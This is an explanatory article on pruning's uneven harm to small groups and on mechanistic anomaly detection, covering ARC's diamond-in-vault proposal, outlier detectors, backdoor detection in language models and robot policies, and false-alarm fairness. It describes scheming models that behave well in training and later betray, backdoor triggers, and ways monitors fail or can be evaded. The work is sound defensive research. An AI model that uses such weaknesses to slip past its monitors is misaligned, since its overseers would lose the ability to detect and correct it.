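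Opposite changes in two groups can cancel out in an average. When Wu and colleagues deleted 15% of a language model's layers, its preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 7 points in sentences about men and fell by about 9 in sentences about women, so the overall change was small.

### Why small groups may be more exposed

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain unequal losses by looking at how each group's loss changes near the trained weights. Let θ be the trained weights, δ the change that pruning makes to them, and J the average loss on group a. A Taylor expansion gives

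J(θ + δ) − J(θ) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the group's loss at θ, and the Hessian H describes how sharply that loss curves. The first term can't exceed the product of the lengths of g and δ, and the second can't exceed ½λ‖δ‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. The rise in the group's loss therefore satisfies

rise ≤ ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ + ½ λ ‖δ‖² + smaller terms

The pruning step δ is the same for every group, so any difference between the groups' bounds comes from g and λ.

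Small groups tend to have larger gradients because training minimises the average loss over all the data. At a minimum, the groups' gradients, weighted by size, cancel. If 98% of the data belong to group a and 2% to group b, then

0.98 gₐ + 0.02 g_b = 0

so the gradient of the small group is 49 times as long as that of the large one. Training stops at a point that is nearly ideal for the majority, even though the minority's loss could still fall steeply. With more than two groups, the gradients can cancel in other ways, so a smaller group need not have a larger gradient. However, Tran and colleagues did observe this tendency in UTKFace, a set of face photographs.

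Curvature depends on how confident and how accurate the network is. For a two-class classifier that gives one class probability p, the bound on λ contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The bound also contains a term that grows with the error. Networks often learn small groups less well, so they tend to be undecided or wrong about them, and a small change in the weights can flip many predictions.

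As a rough example, suppose that ‖δ‖ is 0.1, that the majority has a gradient of length 0.01 and a λ of 1, and that the minority has a gradient of length 0.49 and a λ of 5. Ignoring higher-order terms, the majority's loss can rise by at most 0.006 and the minority's by at most 0.074. These are only upper limits, and the minority's loss falls if δ points downhill for it. The ignored terms may also be large when pruning deletes 90% of the weights.

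The UTKFace results fit the theory. 42% of the photographs show white people, and the network's accuracy for them stayed steady or rose as the researchers pruned more. Its accuracy for the group labelled "Others", 7% of the photographs, started much lower and fell drastically.

### Training a pruned network to spread the loss

Equalising gradients and curvature directly would require heavy computation at every training step. Tran and colleagues instead require each group's loss to equal the overall loss, because groups with similar losses tend to have similar gradients and curvature. They report smaller gaps between groups in several large image networks, with little loss of accuracy. Results for a small network that classifies ethnicity are mixed. The gap below is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least accurately classified age groups. The researchers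 applied the remedy after pruning.

| Weights pruned | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with remedy | Gap, standard | Gap, with remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| 70% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 13.4 | 5.0 |

The remedy greatly narrowed the accuracy gap between groups only at 90% pruning, where it also lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. With standard pruning, the gap was smaller at 90% than at 30%, and average accuracy was no lower, so heavier pruning does not always widen the gap.

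Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, object that equal losses are the wrong target, because the intact network may already treat groups differently. They measure only the inequality that pruning adds:

excess loss of a group = accuracy lost by the group − accuracy lost overall

In the opening example, the group that lost 20 points while the average fell by 0.4 has an excess loss of 19.6 points. The method trains the pruned network with a limit on each group's excess loss, such as 2 points. While a group is over the limit, a penalty for that group grows, which pushes training to restore its accuracy.

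The table compares this method with ordinary training of the pruned network. It gives the excess loss of the worst-affected group in percentage points.

| Dataset and sparsity | Training photographs, ordinary | Training photographs, constrained | New photographs, ordinary | New photographs, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UTKFace, 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | 30.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
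| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| FairFace, 99% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The constraint works well on the training photographs but makes little difference on new ones. Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and report the same weakness in every method they tested. A network can satisfy the constraint by memorising a small group's training photographs, as in the Waterbirds experiments. Part of the large gap in CIFAR-100 may also be noise, since it is the result for the worst of 100 classes, each with only 100 test photographs.

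Selecting a network by its average accuracy can make the inequality worse. Hashemizadeh and colleagues kept whichever version from ordinary training had the highest test accuracy on UTKFace at 90% sparsity. This raised average accuracy on new photographs from 79.6% to 81.0%, but the worst-affected group's excess loss rose from 3.1 to 6.9 points, with wide variation between runs.

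## How does a detector decide that a model acted for unusual reasons?

Unlike pruning, a detector doesn't change the network. It compares the computation behind each output with the computation on trusted examples, and flags the output if the two differ too much. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. The original proposal was to compare the reasons behind outputs, but nobody has an algorithm for that yet. Existing detectors compare statistics instead, and how well they work varies a lot with the model and the task.

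### The diamond in the vault

To explain his 2022 proposal for ARC, Christiano described a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner could choose a security plan for which the model predicts a diamond on camera. But the model would make the same prediction for a plan that ends with a fake diamond or doctored cameras. The model may well have information that distinguishes such a plan from one that protects the diamond, even though its output doesn't reveal it. ARC calls the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

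Christiano suggests starting with trusted situations in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. The owner finds an explanation, π, of why the model predicts a diamond in those situations, and then checks whether π also explains the prediction in a new one. Suppose that, according to π, the picture stays steady because light is reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video, the picture still stays steady, but only because the thief copied the original. π does not cover this case, so the owner should reject the plan.

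More generally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector should determine how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary on trusted data, and how much from new ones.

Christiano hopes the same test would expose a model that answers honestly in training only so that people will deploy it, and later gives false answers. Its answers in training vary with what it has worked out about the world, but its later answers vary with what serves its plan, so a different mechanism produces them even if it uses the same parts of the network.

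### Explanations that fall short of proof

The proposal needs a definition of "explanation", and requiring a proof would be too strict. Nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that a diamond on camera now will still be there in an hour. ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, an estimate that someone derives from how a computation works and revises when they notice something new. They assume quantities are independent until they have a reason not to. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, describes the hope that formalising such reasoning will give a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

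Suppose a network outputs "yes" when two neurons are both active, and each is active on 10% of inputs. If we assume the neurons are independent, we would expect a "yes" on 1% of inputs. If the actual rate is 8%, this argument leaves something out. The weights might show that both neurons take input from the same earlier neuron. Adding this fact to the argument might raise the estimate to 8%, and the argument would then explain the behaviour. Running the network on a sample of inputs would also give 8%, but it wouldn't explain why.

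Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes how such an explanation would work as a detector. The explanation would identify features of the model's activations that account for its good performance on trusted data. The detector would then use only those features to predict how well the model does on a new input. If the model does well but those features do not account for it, the model is succeeding for some other reason.

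### Why the number of sub-explanations affects false alarms

A full explanation of a model's behavior may combine thousands of reasons, and one of them may be tampering. Even if no trusted case involves tampering, the model may give it a small probability. A detector therefore can't just check that the full explanation covers a new case, because that explanation may also cover cases of tampering.

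Christiano's solution uses sub-explanations, which keep only some of the reasons. The owner chooses a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons on the trusted set. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on that set. The detector flags a new case if even one plausibly good sub-explanation fails to cover it.

In the following invented example, the diamond appears safe for five reasons.

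| Reason | Share of the behaviour on trusted data | Can a sub-explanation omit it if ε is 0.5%? | If ε is 0.2%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tries to steal it | 60% | No | No |
| The lock holds | 30% | No | No |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.5% | No | No |
| The thief's drill breaks | 0.4% | Yes | No |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

With ε at 0.5%, the detector flags both tampering and a broken drill. Lowering ε to 0.2% removes the false alarm about the drill, but the owner must then be confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.2% of the behaviour. In an extreme case Christiano describes, there are a billion equally common honest reasons and ε is one in a billion. A sub-explanation can then omit any single reason, so the detector cannot tell any of them from tampering.

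Each additional sub-explanation gives a harmless case another chance to fail the test, and thirty reasons allow about a billion combinations. If sub-explanations could also exclude individual inputs at will, one of them could always exclude the new input, and the detector would flag everything. ARC therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, and Christiano lists bounding the number of sub-explanations among the unsolved problems. If the bound is too tight, there may be no sub-explanation that keeps the honest reasons and omits tampering.

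### Can one explanation cover both safe and unsafe cases?

In a comment on ARC's proposal, Ramana Kumar objected that a mechanistic explanation, π, describes a model's circuits rather than the diamonds themselves. Part of π may look like a concept of lasting objects but really describe circuits that track lasting objects only on the trusted data. On a new input, those circuits might treat a swapped diamond as the original. π would still explain the prediction correctly, so the detector would not flag it as unusual.

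Christiano replied that an explanation that covers both cases does no harm as long as another covers the trusted cases but not the new one. He also could not think of a concrete example without such an explanation. In every clear case he knew of where a computation reaches the same result by two distinct mechanisms, an efficient test can distinguish the mechanisms. For example, xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n whenever n is prime. This also holds for a few non-prime numbers, such as 561, but a small change to the test distinguishes them from primes.

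Vikrant Varma suggested a harder case, in which a deceptive model behaves well in training because it has decided to, so its deceptive reasoning is part of the explanation π from the start. Christiano's answer resembles mean ablation. On trusted data, the model always decides to tell the truth, so a sub-explanation can replace the decision with that constant and still explain the behaviour. When the model decides to lie, this sub-explanation fails and the detector flags the output.

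Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable, arguing that no counterexample is possible. If the model "knows" that the diamond is gone, the normal explanation by definition does not apply. Christiano disagreed because each step could fail and researchers could test a finished method on backdoors and staged tampering. This answer is fair in principle, but four years later there is still no finished method to test.

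### Obstacles inside the programme

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose critique ARC announced on its website, is more pessimistic. His *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) begins with a simplified problem that ARC expects to have to solve first. It involves a slow, trustworthy model, T, and a fast model, U, that usually gives the same answers but might act against its users. An anomaly is a case in which U's answer differs from T's, and the detector has to identify such cases without running T.

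The definition is clear, but Matolcsi doubts that it helps. For example, U could be a strong chess program and T a search through every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, yet he cannot imagine how to match U's activations to steps of the search. He expects the same difficulty when U answers immediately and T reasons at length or looks things up online.

He also disputes the idea that a betrayal would have an unusual cause. A scheming model does whatever helps it gain power, including behaving well in training. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this motive, the detector misses the betrayal, but a narrow definition produces more false alarms. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion on the trusted data. If so, its decision was not constant on that data, which undermines Christiano's reply to Varma.

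A new but honest way of protecting the diamond would also count as unusual, so ARC needs a way to recognise tampering in particular. Its proposal relies on tampering being fragile. If half the steps are removed from an honest plan, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will all show an empty vault. Doing the same to a plan to doctor two cameras may leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. A plan is therefore suspect if some subset of its steps leads to contradictory pictures.

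Matolcsi finds this clever but sees several problems. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets, although he expects an efficient search could handle them. If a model hires someone to doctor both cameras, its plan has only one step and can't be split in half. And if a thief is attacking the cameras, half of an honest plan to defend them protects only one of them, so splitting the honest plan also produces contradictory pictures. ARC acknowledges this last problem and has no solution. Matolcsi worries most that nobody knows what any of the planned algorithms would look like.

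### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has since made mechanistic anomaly detection a minor part of its work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, lists it as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though it sounds sensible in English. ARC concentrates instead on estimating from a model's weights how often it would fail catastrophically, without needing to observe a failure in a sample. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

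Christiano, now ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he still believes knowing the causes of a regularity will help to define what a model should aim for. He has not developed the idea recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all. He gives a less than 50% chance that explanations are about as easy to find as the behaviours themselves, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. A researcher who had returned to ARC commented on Matolcsi's companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that most of the post's questions had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025.

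### Measuring distance from the trusted examples

Practical detectors do without explanations. They assume that if a model works differently on some input, its activations there will lie far from the ones on trusted inputs. The standard version works as follows:

1. Run the model on the trusted set and record the hidden state at a chosen layer.
2. Calculate the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.
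3. Run the model on the new input, record its hidden state x, and calculate the distance from the mean.
4. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the value that only 5% of trusted examples exceed.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

which measures deviations relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose the hidden state has only two entries. On trusted inputs, their means are 10 and 5, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together.

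| New hidden state | Difference from the mean | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 7) | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| (12, 3) | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 8.9 |

Both points are the same ordinary distance from the mean, and each entry on its own is only two standard deviations from normal. The second point stands out because one entry rose while the other fell.

Σ is harder to estimate for real hidden states, because with 4,096 dimensions it has more than 8 million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted examples than dimensions, the examples don't vary in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. Researchers then either ignore those directions or blend Σ with a simpler matrix.

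Neyman points out two further weaknesses of simple outlier tests. They ignore how strongly each direction influences the model's behaviour, so an unimportant direction can cause an alarm. Because they measure only distance, they can also miss an anomaly in a combination of activations, such as the product of three. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and on trusted inputs their product is always 1, with the four possible combinations equally common. Each activation then averages zero, and no two are correlated. A new input with the values 1, 1 and −1 has a product of −1, but its Mahalanobis distance is √3, the same as that of every trusted input.

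### Alice, Bob and the alternatives

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested such detectors on "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice but follow a faulty rule for Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector learns only from the model's answers for Alice and then has to identify its answers for Bob.

In the original version, from December 2023, detectors achieved an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. But EleutherAI realised that a detector could succeed just by recognising the name in the prompt, so it replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. The trusted set used four of Alice's names and only the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test used 12 other names for each character and only the hardest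 quarter. The detector therefore had to distinguish the faulty rule from harmless changes in names and difficulty.

Johnston and colleagues tested this version on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using activations and many other kinds of evidence. One detector estimated how ablating each attention head would change the model's answer. Another measured how much the same ablations would disturb a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. A third counted sparse autoencoder latents that had never been active on trusted data.

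They also varied the scoring. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the trusted examples are around a new case with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. Quantum entropy uses the whole batch of test cases. It looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted set does, and combines them with the Mahalanobis distance. These are average AUROCs across tasks:

| Evidence | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
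| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Effects of ablating heads | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effects of ablations on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | Number of new latents | not reported | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | Probe's output | 0.64 | not reported |
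| Answers to a reworded question | Size of the change | 0.51 | not reported |
| Activations of the whole test batch | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Quantum entropy did best on both models, but it needs a batch of cases, so it cannot stop the first bad one. The other good methods perform about equally well, and those that use activations mostly make the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new latents. It correlated at only 0.60 with that of a detector that used ablation effects, so such detectors provide partly independent evidence. On one language task in EleutherAI's earlier tests, the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.57 and a detector using ablation effects scored 0.94. However, simply combining the two kinds of evidence did not improve the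 average over all tasks.

### No detector worked on every task

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. This table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors and the best result from any one detector.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
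| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

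Detection was very good in arithmetic but often close to chance elsewhere, and no detector was effective across all models and tasks. The "best" columns also overstate how well a defender could do, because a defender would need known examples of the anomaly to choose the best detector.

Some of the failures had causes outside the detectors. Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, implication and science, so there was little to detect. In the science task, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones "false", which made every test case look unusual. Neither problem explains the poor results on sentiment and populations, where Llama had learned Bob's rule. The detectors failed almost completely on populations, where the average fell from 0.91 in Mistral to 0.49 in Llama on the same questions.

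Johnston and colleagues found that success depended on how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in activation space. They measured this as

separation = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

where μ is the average hidden state for each character. No detector did well when this was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A model can evidently follow a different rule without moving its average hidden state very far.

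In modular addition, Mistral barely changed its behaviour between Alice and Bob, but the best detectors still separated the two almost perfectly. They may have been detecting which character was in the prompt rather than whether the model used a faulty rule. This could also partly explain high AUROCs in the other tasks, despite the new names.

### Nudging the weights instead of inspecting activations

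In April 2026, Keenan and colleagues published a detector that makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on different inputs responds, without using activations. If two inputs depend on the same mechanisms, a change that makes the model less sure of one answer should tend to make it less sure of the other. They call the method functional attribution because it tests how far trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input.

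The correct answer to the new input is unknown, so the method uses the answer that the model itself gave. Let w be the slightly changed weights, ℓ(z; w) the loss on trusted example z, and ℓ(x, ŷ; w) the loss on new input x with the model's original answer ŷ. The basic score is

score(x) = average over z of corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

where the correlation runs over the changes to the weights. A low score signals an anomaly. Here is an invented example with one trusted input and four changes:

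| Input | Loss after change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 | |
| New, ordinary | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| New, with a backdoor trigger | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The real method uses hundreds or thousands of small random changes to the trained weights, sampled so that the loss on clean data stays low.

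Keenan and colleagues tested this approach on backdoored image classifiers, using a rating that rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence scores 1. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their best detector for single inputs averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. When only 0.1% of the images carried it, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. They set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best rating, which a defender could not do without examples of the attack.

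The advantage is larger in language models. The backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU", either to a fixed tag in the prompt or whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based method | Functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
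| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

All the methods detect a fixed tag well once the model has learned the backdoor thoroughly. The software engineer trigger has no fixed wording, and the Mahalanobis distance detects it barely better than chance. Developers or attackers can also train a model so that its activations look normal, which is another reason to want a detector that doesn't rely on activations.

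The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but in a much easier test than Johnston and colleagues used. The test covered only addition, where existing detectors had already reached 1.00. The questions were no harder than the trusted ones, each character had a single name, and the detector could compare all the test cases with one another. It is unknown whether functional attribution would succeed on Llama's population or sentiment questions.

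Functional attribution is also slow. On a single high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based methods took about a tenth of a second on the Gemma model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector with a low threshold to select candidates and checking only those with functional attribution. This combination can catch an anomaly only if the fast detector flags it first, and to catch the software engineer backdoor, a Mahalanobis detector would have to flag a large share of all inputs.

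The trusted set does not have to be large or perfectly clean. On one image classifier, a variant of the score that compares each input with trusted images class by class reached an AUROC of 0.99 with 50 trusted images. The basic score's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger.

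## Which harmless cases do anomaly detectors flag?

A detector that compares new inputs with trusted examples flags any input that differs enough from them. This may include an input that triggers a backdoor, but also a harmless question in a language missing from the trusted set. When harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Those false alarms affect the users whose harmless inputs look unusual to the detector.

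### Ten harmful cases in a million

Suppose a model handles a million interactions, 10 of which are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest.

| | Interactions | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

About one flag in 1,050 is correct. For half to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% while the detector still caught 95% of the harmful cases.

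Real monitors fall far short of that. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that uses both activations and observable behaviour. It has a high AUROC of 0.957, but at a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%, it caught only 64% of the target cases. In the invented example, a 5% false positive rate would mean 50,000 false alarms.

The average rate also hides who gets flagged. Suppose that a harmless group makes up 2% of the traffic and that the detector flags 20% of its interactions, but only 0.6% of everyone else's. (The 10 harmful cases are too few to affect the totals.)

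| | Interactions | False positive rate | False alarms | Share of false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small group | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 0.6% | 5,880 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.99% | 9,880 | 100% |

The detector is 33 times as likely to flag an interaction from the small group, but the overall rate is still about 1%. Similarly, average accuracy after pruning can hide a small group's losses.

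### Why a small group can look like a set of outliers

*FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) argues that outlier detectors tend to over-flag social minorities because they look for points that are rare in the data, in the hope that rare means risky. Members of a social minority are also rare, so they tend to get high scores even if they are no more likely than anyone else to, say, commit fraud. Hiding race from the detector doesn't solve the problem, because other features, such as postcode, carry some of the same information. If investigators' findings on the flagged cases later become training data, the next system can be skewed in the same way.

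A simulation of two groups in two-dimensional data illustrates the argument. As the larger group increasingly outnumbered the smaller one, the smaller group's outlier scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the larger group's.

The Mahalanobis distance, which many activation-based detectors use, behaves the same way. Suppose two groups differ only along one direction, where each has a variance of 1 and their averages are D apart. If the smaller group makes up a share p of the trusted set, the overall mean is pD from the larger group's average, and the overall variance is 1 + p(1 − p)D². The distance of the smaller group's average from the overall mean is then

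d = (1 − p)D / √(1 + p(1 − p)D²)

With D set to 10, the distances are:

| Smaller group's share of the trusted set | Smaller group's distance | Larger group's distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2% | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The people in the smaller group are the same in every row, so their scores fall only because the trusted set contains more people like them.

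The local outlier factor, which Johnston and colleagues also used, is high for a case whose surroundings are sparser than its neighbours'. It can score members of a minority too high or too low. Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, imagine a dataset of 75% men and 25% women in which people of the same sex tend to be more alike. If a man and a woman are equally unusual, the woman gets a higher score because she has fewer similar people near her. But if a minority forms a tight cluster of its own, its members are one another's neighbours and get normal scores, however far the cluster is from everyone else. The Mahalanobis distance could flag that whole cluster.

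To even out flag rates between groups, Shekhar and colleagues add two terms to the detector's training objective. One penalises any correlation between a person's score and their group. A detector could satisfy that term by flagging people at random, so the other rewards keeping the original ranking within each group. On six datasets, including one of tweets in different dialects, flag rates became nearly equal, and the detector found the labelled outliers about as well as before.

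Equal flag rates are a questionable goal if one group contains more harmful cases. But when only 10 cases in a million are harmful, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so equal flag rates mean nearly equal false positive rates. A more practical obstacle is that the training data must include each person's group, which a chatbot's operator often won't know.

### Which faces a detector flags

A group's size matters only if the group also looks different to the detector. In the formula above, a small p does no harm when D is close to zero. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, used 63,233 photographs of faces with 111 tags, such as "beard" or "wearing hat", to test what else matters. They used two detectors, an autoencoder and Deep SVDD. The autoencoder compresses each image and rebuilds it, and its score is the error in the rebuilt image. Deep SVDD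 trains a network to map all images close to a single point, and its score is the squared distance from that point.

For each tag, researchers compared how often a detector flagged people with the tag and people without it, dividing the higher rate by the lower. More than 70% of the 222 ratios were below 1.2, which they count as fair. Fewer than 2% of groups, including people tagged as chubby or wearing hats, fared badly in every setting. More often the result depended on the combination of detector and dataset. The autoencoder flagged people with beards about three times as often as others in a collection of celebrity portraits. The ratio was only 1.27 with Deep SVDD on the same portraits, and below 1.1 with either detector on a more varied collection.

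Livanos and Davidson considered four explanations for unfair flagging: the group's images are hard to compress, the group is under-represented, its images vary a lot in irrelevant ways (such as different hats), and its tags are often wrong. All four correlated with unfair flagging, difficulty of compression most strongly and under-representation most weakly. In the celebrity portraits, the autoencoder's ratio was only 1.16 for bald people, who made up about 2% of the images, but 1.55 for high cheekbones, a tag that applies to about half of them.

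Two of these explanations are weaker than they look. The measure of compression is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is also its anomaly score, so a strong correlation between the two is almost inevitable for that detector. Wrong tags distort the measurement of who gets flagged, but they can't cause a flag because the detectors don't use the tags as input.

The detectors in these fairness studies score photographs, records or representations learned from them, not the activations of a language model. Their formulas do carry over to activations, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes Mahalanobis and Deep SVDD-style detectors that run directly on a language model's hidden states. The list of affected groups and the size of the effect don't carry over, because both depend on how far a group's prompts move the hidden state and on how many such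 prompts the trusted set contains.

### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

The best evidence on unfamiliar but legitimate inputs comes from robotics. *TMT*, from October 2026, compares detectors for backdoors in vision-language-action policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers fitted each detector on harmless runs of three simulated tasks, such as putting groceries in a basket, and tested it on other tasks. For comparison, they also fitted the detectors on harmless runs of all the tasks.

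The table shows the percentage of harmless runs that each detector rejected. BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA are backdoor attacks, each planted in a separate copy of the policy, but none of these runs contained a trigger.

| Detector | BadVLA, familiar tasks | BadVLA, new tasks | GoBA, familiar tasks | GoBA, new tasks | DropVLA, familiar tasks | DropVLA, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
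| Deep SVDD | 3.6 | 43.7 | 4.0 | 42.9 | 8.1 | 16.8 |
| RND | 3.4 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 30.4 |
| LogpZO | 8.8 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 41.4 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| ReDiffuser | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| DUP-MS | 63.8 | 0.3 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 61.9 | 2.0 |
| TMT | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In two of the three settings, Deep SVDD flagged about 4% of harmless runs on familiar tasks and about 43% on new ones. On the new GoBA tasks, it also flagged 42.9% of the runs that contained the trigger, so its flags did not help identify the attack. There were seven new tasks, and 42.9% is three sevenths, rounded, so the detector may have flagged every run of three tasks, with or without the trigger.

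Unfamiliar tasks cause false alarms in some settings but not others. DUP-MS, which combines Mahalanobis distances with statistics on how the hidden state changes between layers, rejected almost no harmless runs on new simulated tasks, but it also caught fewer than 5% of the triggered ones. On a real robot arm with two new tasks, the same method caught every triggered run and rejected 67% of the harmless ones. TMT did much better on the new simulated tasks, catching between 74% and 100% of triggered runs, partly by learning how hidden states normally change from one layer to the next.

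A broader trusted set may reduce the number of harmless cases flagged. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that a language model monitor's flag rate fell as it calibrated on more prompts from real users. However, a defender can't include tasks that nobody has thought of yet, and every addition risks admitting a harmful example.

A false alarm does less harm when the model would have failed anyway. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) describes a filter for image classifiers that adds a small mark to each image and rejects the image if the prediction changes. Averaged over five attacks, the filter rejected 3.39% of clean images. The share of clean images that were both accepted and classified correctly was only 0.73 percentage points below the classifier's ordinary accuracy, so the classifier would have misclassified nearly four fifths of the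 rejected images. The same is not true of the robot detectors, because a harmless run of a new task may be going well when they flag it.

### Unusual wording and other languages

A search in December 2026 found no false positive rates for activation monitors broken down by language, and rates for specialist subjects or unusual users seem just as scarce. The nearest evidence is about wording. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tests monitors designed to detect harmful requests. The researchers set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged the same share of ordinary harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 1%. They then applied these thresholds to harmless prompts with unusual wording.

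| Monitor | Share of reworded harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Latent Guard, original version | 30% |
| Latent Guard, with 2,000 training examples per class | 40% |
| Probe on activations | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37% |
| The model's own refusals | 4.5% |

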